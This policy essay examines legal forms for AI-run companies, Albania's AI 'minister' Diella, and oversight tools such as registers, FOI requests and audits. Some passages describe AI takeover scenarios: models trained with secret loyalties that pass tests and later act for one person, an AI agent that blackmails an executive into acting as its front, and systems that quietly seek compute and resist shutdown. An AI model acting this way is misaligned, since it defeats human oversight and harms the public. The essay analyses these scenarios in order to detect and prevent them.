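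Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks this protection would encourage owners to use riskier AI models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Suppose a business strategy has a 95% chance of earning $200,000 and a 5% chance of causing $5 million of damage. On average it earns $190,000 and causes $250,000 of damage, leaving people as a whole $60,000 worse off. But an owner with only $100,000 at stake can expect to gain $190,000 and lose $5,000, and so would still choose the strategy.

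Another clause might remove much of that incentive by requiring the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", a duty that creditors can enforce. If the AI agent caused $5 million of damage, the branch's liabilities would far exceed its assets, and its creditors could argue that the holding company must make up the difference. If they were right, the liability shield would give the holding company little protection. But the draft also makes the AIC solely responsible for its debts, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Even if the creditors won, the holding company might have nothing left, and the five investors behind it would have limited liability too.

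The owner would also lose protection by using the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or by letting it do business outside its stated purpose. "Willful" here also covers a person who should have known that the conduct was illegal.

One provision of the draft addresses crimes without a guilty human. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its own training and data, and that it intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If an AIC's sales agent bribed a customer's chief executive, a claimant would not need to find a person at the AIC who had intended the bribe. The presumption would help most in civil claims against the AIC, but it wouldn't prove that the human owner had done anything wrong.

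### The argument over the plan

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would probably fail, whereas a legal form gives people harmed by an AI agent a specific entity to sue. They warn that without an accountable legal form in the United States, autonomous businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court.

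Both have something to gain. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. In June she told a meeting that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI legal services and leads the state's partnership with industry on the plan. Delaware paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media.

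The warning about offshore companies is also less persuasive than it looks, because a business that would move abroad to avoid the courts is unlikely to stay for a trial program that requires it to keep logs and accept a state shutdown order. Delaware would more likely attract businesses that were already willing to obey the law but wanted to know what it required.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, had claimed at the June meeting that nobody is clearly accountable when today's AI agents cause harm. That seems too strong, since a tribunal readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Hoffman's objection is harder to answer because an ordinary LLC can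 already use an AI agent and limit its owner's liability. The AIC mainly adds stronger liability protection and exemptions from state rules. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the shield to be too generous and sees no developed policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied to such criticism that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft defines liability by identifying a company that has to pay, but it also shields others by limiting when they have to.

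Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do, and that nobody yet knows how selective the committee would be. The draft supports his second point, since it lets an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking and leaves the rest to the committee's judgement. State senator Stephanie Hansen said that recent escapes of AI agents from test environments gave her pause. Callahan answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, and compared Delaware's legal sandbox to a fire code, which nobody scraps because a fire got through a wall. The comparison is partly fair, but Delaware's sandbox relies on the owner's technical ability to switch the agent off.

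### The inquiry in Congress

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* adds that he feared regulatory capture, in which established companies use the rules to keep out competitors. He set a deadline of 9 November for the documents he requested, which go back to January 2025 and include officials' chats with AI systems.

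Meyer first responded by asking why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election. It is unclear whether Delaware has since supplied the documents. Comer's party lost the House in that election, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain control and the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. Comer will then lose the chair, and his successor may or may not pursue the matter. Burns, a Democrat, has said that concern about AI is not partisan.

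At the end of November, the bill was still waiting for the January 2027 session, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). It needs a three-fifths vote in both chambers because it imposes a tax. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, said in October that Delaware's wider AI Commission had questions and had not yet sent the draft to the governor or the legislature.

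Its contents may also have changed. Delaware Public Media describes a ban on all financial services and a lawyer's review of the AI agent's logs, while Fasken describes guardrails that each AIC must have in its software before starting. None of these are in the June draft, so they could come from a later version or from what officials intend to require. Requiring an independent lawyer to review the logs would be a substantial improvement.

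### Tying an action to an owner and to an agent

The A-corp, or "algorithmic corporation", is a more theoretical version of the same idea. Humans own it, AI agents run it, and it can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The legal scholars who proposed it want it to provide two kinds of identity.

"Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. If an agent overcharges a haulier in an A-corp's name, the haulier knows whom to sue without having to know which program wrote the email.

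"Thick" identity distinguishes one lasting AI agent from another. This matters when the owner cannot fully control the agents, so the law also has to influence the agents directly. A fine has little effect on a program that will be gone tomorrow, or on a program with a thousand copies when only one misbehaved. The scholars want to sort these shifting copies into separate units with stable goals.

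Under their solution, an A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need. Those agents would have good reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, because anyone else might spend the resources on something different. Over time, each company should settle into a fairly coherent unit that loses something it values if a court fines it, without an official having to decide which copies count as the same agent. This assumes that the agents plan ahead and care what happens to the company. Claudius, which abolished its discount codes and then offered them again within days, did not yet fit that assumption.

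Delaware's AIC would provide thin identity, because each company would have one named owner, but it would do much less for thick identity. The owner may change the AI agent's structure, abilities and training without telling the state, as long as a summary in the company's private operating agreement remains correct. A very different agent could therefore take over the business under the same name and registration number, so a log of model changes would help an investigator more than the registration number.

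Like the AIC, the European "proxy agency", a limited company run by an AI system, leaves legal responsibility with the company and the humans who control it. But its owners could use an existing company form, so they would not need a new statute like Delaware's and would not get the new liability shield that comes with it.

All three designs tie the business to an owner on paper, but that may reveal little. The public certificate for the freight broker's American branch, for example, would name the holding company but none of the five investors, and American companies no longer report their owners to the federal government. Delaware's committee could ask for the investors' names, but the draft doesn't require it to, and the answer would be confidential.

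### Laws against AI persons and AI officers

In 2022 Idaho passed a one-sentence law under which AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers plants, land, bodies of water and the weather, and legislators seem to have been at least as concerned about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about AI.

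Neither law addresses who runs a company. An LLC is already a legal person, and the program that chooses its suppliers doesn't have to be one. Even Bayern's LLC without members would not obviously break either law, and neither would a Delaware AIC, which would own property and sign contracts while its AI agent remained software. A judge in Utah could refuse to treat the agent as a person and still enforce the company's contract.

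Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is much closer to a ban on AI-run companies. It would deny AI systems personhood, declare them nonsentient and bar them from owning property. It would also forbid them to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. Responsibility for harm would stay with the people and organisations that develop, own or use the system. If the bill does not pass by the end of 2026, it will lapse with Ohio's two-year legislative session.

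There is a reasonable case for requiring a human officer, who would be the kind of safeguard that LoPucki sees in human collaborators. A ban would also prevent owners from blaming an AI "chief executive" for their own decisions.

But the Ohio bill is clearer about who can hold a title than about who can make decisions. Manfred's company, Aineko LLC, is registered in Ohio. Under the bill, its founder could name himself as manager, let the agent keep running the business and sign whatever needed signing. The bill would do some good if he read and understood what he signed. Otherwise, it would turn an openly AI-run company into one with a human front. Rules requiring human directors already support a trade in nominees, and a ban on AI officers would probably expand it.

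### What happens to a hidden controller

The two policies affect the four arrangements that could lie behind the freight broker's contract in different ways.

| Who is really deciding | If AI-run companies can register | If the law bans AI officers |
|---|---|---|
| The planning system, openly | The company can register and needs no front | A human must take the office |
| The planning system, because the chief executive defers to it | No change unless the law requires such firms to register | No change, because she already holds the office |
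| An AI agent that has bribed, deceived or threatened her | It has little reason to register and can keep its front | Its front becomes more useful |
| An investor behind the software | He can hide behind a holding company | He can hide behind the chief executive |

Registration helps only those with no reason to hide. An AI agent that had gained control of the freight broker through blackmail would gain nothing from applying, since it would have to disclose who owned the company and how to switch the agent off. An investor who was cheating his partners would not want to keep a signed record of his instructions either. Delaware's draft does not require either of them to register, because it leaves the rules for ordinary LLCs unchanged.

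Registration could still make dishonest companies easier to find. Imagine 100 AI-run companies, of which 10 have something serious to hide. If 80 of the 90 honest ones register, only 20 remain unregistered, and half of those have something serious to hide. An inspector who finds an unregistered AI-run company then has more reason to investigate it. But this works only if honest companies find registration worthwhile. They might not, since the trial is short, bars them from dealing with individuals, and requires capital that an ordinary LLC doesn't need. Inspectors must also be able to tell AI-run companies from the far larger number that merely use AI.

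A ban has the opposite effect. Honest owners would either put a human back in charge or find one just to sign, and the companies that only found a signatory would look the same as the 10 with something to hide. The ban would probably stop some careless owners from leaving software unsupervised, but it would do little to stop an agent that had already found a human front, because on paper the company would be obeying the law.

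### The enforcement each policy would need

Registration would catch hidden AI control only if running an unregistered AI-managed company were an offence and the law defined such a company carefully. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision". Under a registration rule with the same wording, the freight broker's chief executive could keep the firm off the register by approving a batch of proposals every morning. A better definition would depend on whether she had the information, time and staff to refuse them, much as the test in IFRS 10 depends on whether a right is practical to use.

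The register would also need the names of the humans behind each owner. The draft sensibly bars one AIC from owning another, and it dissolves an AIC that loses its only member, regardless of its operating agreement. These rules close the gap that Bayern's memberless LLC depends on, but only for the AIC itself. Its owner could still be an ordinary LLC that follows an algorithm, if that LLC passed the committee's checks. Officials would therefore have to trace control up to a human and check again during the trial, because people can sell or abandon a holding company without changing the name on the AIC's certificate.

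Officials should also keep their own copy of the logs and occasionally order a shutdown without warning. An agent that kept trading after such an order would show that the owner's oath was false. These measures would cost money, and Delaware intends to cover the trial's costs with application fees. A state competing for AICs will be tempted to keep fees low and supervision light.

Enforcing a ban on AI officers would take most of the same detective work, because inspectors would have to check whether the person named on the form was really in control. They could use the same behavioural tests and financial checks as for any suspected front. Most executives who failed would probably be hiding nothing, so it would make more sense to order their companies to restore proper supervision and to prosecute only those who had knowingly sold their signatures.

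Legislators could also deter people from acting as fronts by making it an offence to lend one's name to a company that an undisclosed person or system controls, and by offering leniency to anyone who reports the arrangement early. An executive who was taking bribes or giving in to threats would then have more to fear from staying silent, though the change would not help where an agent had deceived the executive.

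## Governments whose officials front for automated systems

A criminal law against fronting for a hidden controller works only if someone is willing to prosecute. If a minister is the suspected front, the police, the prosecutors and those who write the criminal law may all belong to the same government.

Fronting is also harder to recognise in a government, because ministers routinely sign other people's decisions. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have generally treated a decision that a civil servant takes in a minister's name as the minister's own. Signing 200 letters that she did not write is a normal part of a minister's job. If software had written them, her signature would look the same, and she could truthfully say that ministers seldom draft their own letters.

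A state has no owners, so an investigator has to start with an office and work out who influences the person holding it. At the freight broker, by contrast, an investigator can list the five investors and ask which of them gained from a contract.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A company that hides its books from its auditor is usually breaking the law, but a government may lawfully withhold papers about defence, intelligence or unfinished policy, often for good reasons. The same exemptions would protect a defence minister who approved every target that an AI system proposed.

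A government can also change many of the rules that apply to it. A government with a parliamentary majority can create a post, decide who may inspect its work and delay an inquiry into it, whereas the freight broker can't repeal section 251 of the Companies Act. In September 2025 Albania's government announced a piece of software as a minister.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get official documents. Eight months later the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). On 18 September he showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, claimed to be "constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and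 the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

The president's decrees gave Diella no legal power. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama and made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The decree that appointed the cabinet three days later repeated this. DW notes that Diella was not on the list of ministers and that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

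Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It said the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet and could not, on their own, create new powers or state bodies.

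The court held that it could not review the passages in the way the opposition wanted, because they concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule. It also found that the members had not shown that anyone had taken a power that belonged to them. It did not rule that the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reports that the cabinet's own website, meanwhile, described Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

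There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The website credits Diella with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents that carry its digital seal. Those figures measure help-desk activity. A seal presumably shows that the document came through the platform, not that software decided who was entitled to it.

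The plans have also become more modest. In November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork, while Diella would keep a file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. If he keeps that promise, manual checks will probably do more to reduce corruption than giving Diella the title of minister has.

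### The investigation of Diella's makers

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. A court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews, summarising work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Courts have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million.

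These are still accusations. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged suspects but indicted nobody. On 26 August, police arrested a businessman who had been wanted for months and whom prosecutors consider one of the group's leaders, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). Karçanaj has left her post and must report to the prosecutors twice a month, as Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported in October. She was still reporting to them in November.

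The case gives Albanians a reason to ask who can change Diella's instructions. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with the software, because the contracts for developing Diella are not among the suspect tenders. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) adds that no independent watchdog examines how the system works.

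### Choosing a winner without touching the software

According to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*, prosecutors suspect that AKSHI's leaders favoured some companies by setting unlawful criteria for tenders. An incorruptible scoring program would not prevent this. Suppose firm A bids €8 million for a contract and firm B bids €10 million. The program gives firm A's cheaper bid 100 points for price and firm B's bid proportionally fewer, then adds a score for quality to each.

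| | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 60 | 88 | 72 |
| Firm B | 80 | 90 | 83 | 87 |

The arithmetic is correct in both cases. An official who can roughly predict the firms' offers can pick the winner by choosing the weights, and the government can still announce that an impartial AI system made the choice. People also decide what the state buys, which documents the software receives and who hears an appeal.

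Diella is the reverse of a human front, much like the AI manager that supposedly dismissed the shop worker in San Francisco. People make the decisions, but the software has the title, which draws attention away from them. The Albanian actor Anila Bisha, who says the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, sued the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company that worked on the avatar, and Rama, according to DW. The government denies misusing her likeness. A firm that lost a tender would have more parties to consider, including whoever wrote the criteria and whoever supplied the data.

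The Constitutional Court said that using a tool cannot transfer an official's legal power, so the official or body that holds the power remains responsible for whatever the AI system does. The court also said that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The losing firm would then know whom to hold responsible, but still not who had chosen the winner.

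Software could also make tenders more honest, and a spreadsheet would work as well as anything more complex. If the government published the scoring weights before firms bid and each score afterwards, a losing firm could repeat the calculation and see exactly where it lost.

### A few people behind many offices

Albania's constitution and decrees at least show that Rama is responsible for Diella. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people whose control over a government's AI systems would not appear in any decree. They argue that AI systems more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their argument about secret loyalties runs roughly as follows.

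1. Anyone who wants to seize a state needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians. These people can refuse, delay or warn others.
2. Once AI systems can do their work, whoever commands the systems no longer needs their cooperation.
3. A senior person at an AI developer trains a model to serve him secretly. The model behaves normally in tests.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt the model because it is good at the work. If it also helps to build later models, it can pass the loyalty on to them.
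5. When enough of the state depends on these systems, they act together on his behalf.

The paper's example of the last step is military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. The same steps could work in ordinary government offices without soldiers. One ministry's system could rank bids slightly higher when they come from friends of the person it secretly favors, another could leave his critics off the shortlist for judgeships, and a third could omit reports about him from the intelligence summary. Each minister would unknowingly act as a human front by signing a recommendation that looked reasonable.

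Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes that don't require secret loyalty. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. The first may be the more immediate concern for a country such as Albania, where the agency that runs the AI minister already belongs to the prime minister.

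"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that no insider has a monopoly. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. This last step seems the easiest to start now. If two unrelated systems summarise the same intelligence and only one leaves out a report, someone can ask why.

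The argument depends on AI systems that can replace officials and soldiers almost completely, which no government has yet installed. Even if such systems arrive, the conspirator has to hide his work from colleagues who see the training data, and any of them might talk. Davidson and colleagues would answer that fewer humans will see the data as AI systems take over the research. That is plausible, but the conspiracy would then depend on automation inside the developer as well as in the government. Technical audits might also find the loyalty, although the auditors who had only a customer's access to a model with a hidden objective failed to find that objective.

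An ambitious leader may not need AI that is secretly trained to be loyal, since elected leaders have often weakened courts and elections with the help of human loyalists. But human loyalists can change sides when a leader looks weak, and AI would remove that check.

The safeguards could also backfire. Sharing a powerful system with more groups gives more people the chance to misuse it, and closer government supervision of developers would help a leader who was planning to seize power. A rule that AI systems must refuse unlawful orders requires somebody to decide which orders are unlawful, and if the developer decides, a private company gains a veto over the government.

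### When there is no human behind the software

A state's AI systems might also pursue an objective that nobody gave them, perhaps because of an accident in training. Ministers would still sign the recommendations, so for a long time this could look the same as a conspiracy to control the systems. An investigator who suspects a conspiracy can ask who benefits, trace payments and offer a conspirator leniency. But if there is no conspirator, decisions might gradually come to favour outcomes that benefit nobody in particular, such as more computing power for the systems and fewer chances for people to switch them off.

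Those patterns would be weak evidence on their own. Officials often want more computing power for ordinary reasons, and a human conspirator would also want the systems to be hard to switch off.

Some safeguards work better against a person who secretly controls a model than against a model with an unwanted objective of its own. Giving several groups access to the same model makes it harder for one person to monopolise, but does little good if every copy has the same unwanted objective. An audit that looks for favours to a particular person could miss an objective that has no beneficiary. Buying from different suppliers helps against both problems, provided the suppliers did not train their models in the same way. In a third case, which Kulveit and colleagues describe, officials slowly lose control because they stop checking, even though no person or model has a hidden aim. A government would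 need to know which problem it faced before choosing a remedy, since arresting somebody would solve only the first.

### Records of who decided, and on what advice

The most useful evidence is usually an ordinary file recording what officials knew, who advised them and what they did next. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a good example because the automated part was simple. From 2015 to 2019 the government used tax records to estimate whether people had received too much in benefits, often by spreading a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, even when she was properly claiming unemployment benefit, and the government would then demand money she did not owe.

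A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. It found from emails, drafts and witness testimony that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, and that the proposal later put to ministers omitted the warning. People who received the demands saw a computer's calculation, but the scheme could be traced through the files to named officials and ministers.

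The commission could compel evidence, but it began years after the harm. Its method also depends on written records from officials. If a minister asks an AI system for advice, the equivalent of the lawyers' warning may exist only in a chat that nobody has filed. Governments could require officials to save the prompt, the reply and the model version with any decision the AI system helped make. An investigator could then see whether the minister had asked for options or for a justification for a decision she had already made.

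### Asking for an official's prompts

In March 2025 New Scientist published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which one of its journalists had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle's department refused a request that also covered his personal use, but granted one limited to his official use. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant.

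The case showed that a minister's prompts can count as official records that the public may request, though it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT was running the department. The magazine's request succeeded partly because Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT, so the magazine knew what to ask for. It is harder to request records of a tool that nobody outside the department has heard of.

The prompts show what the minister asked, but not whether he followed the answer. To find out, an investigator would compare the reply with the minister's decision and with the advice of civil servants. That advice is harder to get, because the Act lets departments withhold papers on the formulation of policy if the public interest favours secrecy. The Act also exempts information on national security. A central department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which is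 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. A minister who used an AI system every day could create more text than an official could search in that time.

Freedom of information requests have revealed more about systems that affect large numbers of people. With one request, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of software that Britain's welfare department used to look for fraud in claims for benefit advances. The assessment, which the Guardian reported on in December 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups of claimants. The department maintained that a human always made the final decision.

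### Registers of government algorithms

A public register lets people learn that a system exists before they ask about it. Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers who owns the tool, how it fits into the decision and what the human reviewer does.

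Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the requirement began. The Public Law Project had launched its own register in 2023 with about 40 tools, many found through freedom of information requests. So far, registers seem to help people ask questions more than they expose anything by themselves, because departments write the entries for systems they may want to hide. A minister's private use of a chatbot would not appear in a register.

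The European Union's AI Act will go further by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must normally keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Developers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must also register their use of them.

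These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As originally adopted, the Act set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use by public authorities.

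The Act leaves gaps for the kind of system described at the start of this section. It does not apply to AI used solely for defence or national security, and the public can't see database entries on policing, migration or border control. DW suggests that the Act would treat a system like Diella as high-risk and require a human to sign off every algorithm that influences public administration. That seems too broad, because the Act's high-risk list covers benefits, policing, migration and courts but not procurement. The Act doesn't bind Albania yet, because the country is only a candidate for EU membership. Even if Albania joined, a system that scored tenders might not fall under the strictest rules.

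A human overseer with the right to override the system could still be a front. A minister could cut the overseer's staff or double her workload, and the register would stay the same.

### Officials' money and foreign masters

Many countries require senior officials to declare their assets, and these declarations are most useful when someone compares them with bank records. Shpend Ahmeti, a former mayor of Pristina in Kosovo, went on trial in July 2026 accused of failing to declare €172,600 from 2018 to 2022, according to Telegrafi's *Aktakuza për 172 mijë eurot e padeklaruara* (2026). He denies the offence and says the money was help from his family. He also says Kosovo's anti-corruption agency checked him for the same years and never raised a problem.

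According to Telegrafi's *Shpend Ahmeti përfundimisht pritet të gjykohet nën akuzën për deklarim të rremë* (2026), an appeal court allowed Ahmeti's trial to go ahead based on cash deposits, transfers from his mother and a financial expert's report. If Ahmeti is right about the agency's checks, a routine review of declarations had missed the deposits that now make up the prosecution's case. The deposits don't show whether anyone influenced his decisions, and prosecutors haven't accused him in this case of taking a bribe. Reviewing declarations also wouldn't identify an official who obeyed an AI system out of habit, because that official would have nothing to declare.

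Foreign agent laws cover a different relationship, the one between an agent and a foreign principal. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal to register, and another law forbids public officials to act as such agents. Britain opened a foreign influence register in July 2025. In July 2024 a jury in New York convicted Robert Menendez, then a US senator, of offences that included bribery and conspiring to act as an agent of Egypt. Investigators had found more than $480,000 in cash and several gold bars in his home, and more than $70,000 in a bank deposit box. He had not registered, so the law was useful mainly for prosecuting him.

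Laws on foreign influence would help if a foreign government had paid a minister to install its AI system, or had told a supplier to plant instructions in the system. They would not cover an AI system with no foreign government or other principal behind it, and a minister who did not know about the instructions would hardly count as anyone's agent. Governments can also use such laws against their critics, as Russia has done since 2012. A country that suspects hidden AI control might therefore do better to extend its rules on officials' outside interests than to write a broad new law on foreign influence.

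### Auditors and courts

An audit office can look inside a system without the owner's permission. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over their performance, possible bias or inadequate protection against unauthorised access. Knowing who has access matters most here, because a person who can alter a government's software without leaving a trace can influence the decisions of a minister who relies on it, with no need for bribery.

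An audit office can also compare decisions across ministries, which individual ministers can't easily do. Suppose a group of companies normally wins 20% of public contracts, and software with a secret loyalty has raised this to 30%. In a ministry with 20 contracts, the group would win about six instead of four, which often happens by chance. Across 1,000 contracts, it would win about 300 instead of 200. Chance alone would usually move that total by only about a dozen, so the extra 100 would be almost impossible to explain as luck. The auditor would still need to know which companies belonged together and whether they had simply started making better bids.

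In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify people at higher risk of benefit fraud. The government had not disclosed how the system calculated the risk, and the court held that the law behind it was not transparent enough to protect people's privacy. The judges didn't need to find out what the software was doing, because the government's failure to explain it was part of the case against using it.

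But a court needs somebody with the right to sue, as Albania's opposition found out over Diella, and it may need the cooperation of the politicians under investigation. In a separate Albanian case, an anti-corruption court suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, and SPAK asked parliament to lift her immunity so that it could arrest her. Tirana Times reported in early 2026 that the ruling majority had put off the request for more than six weeks, saying that the Constitutional Court had yet to rule on her suspension. According to ACQJ's *The Balluku Case*, a legal adviser to the president raised a serious argument on the government's side, warning that if a court could suspend one minister, prosecutors might in theory get it to suspend a whole cabinet. The same immunity would protect a minister who was fronting for an AI system, and the members of parliament deciding whether to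 lift it might be taking advice from that system.
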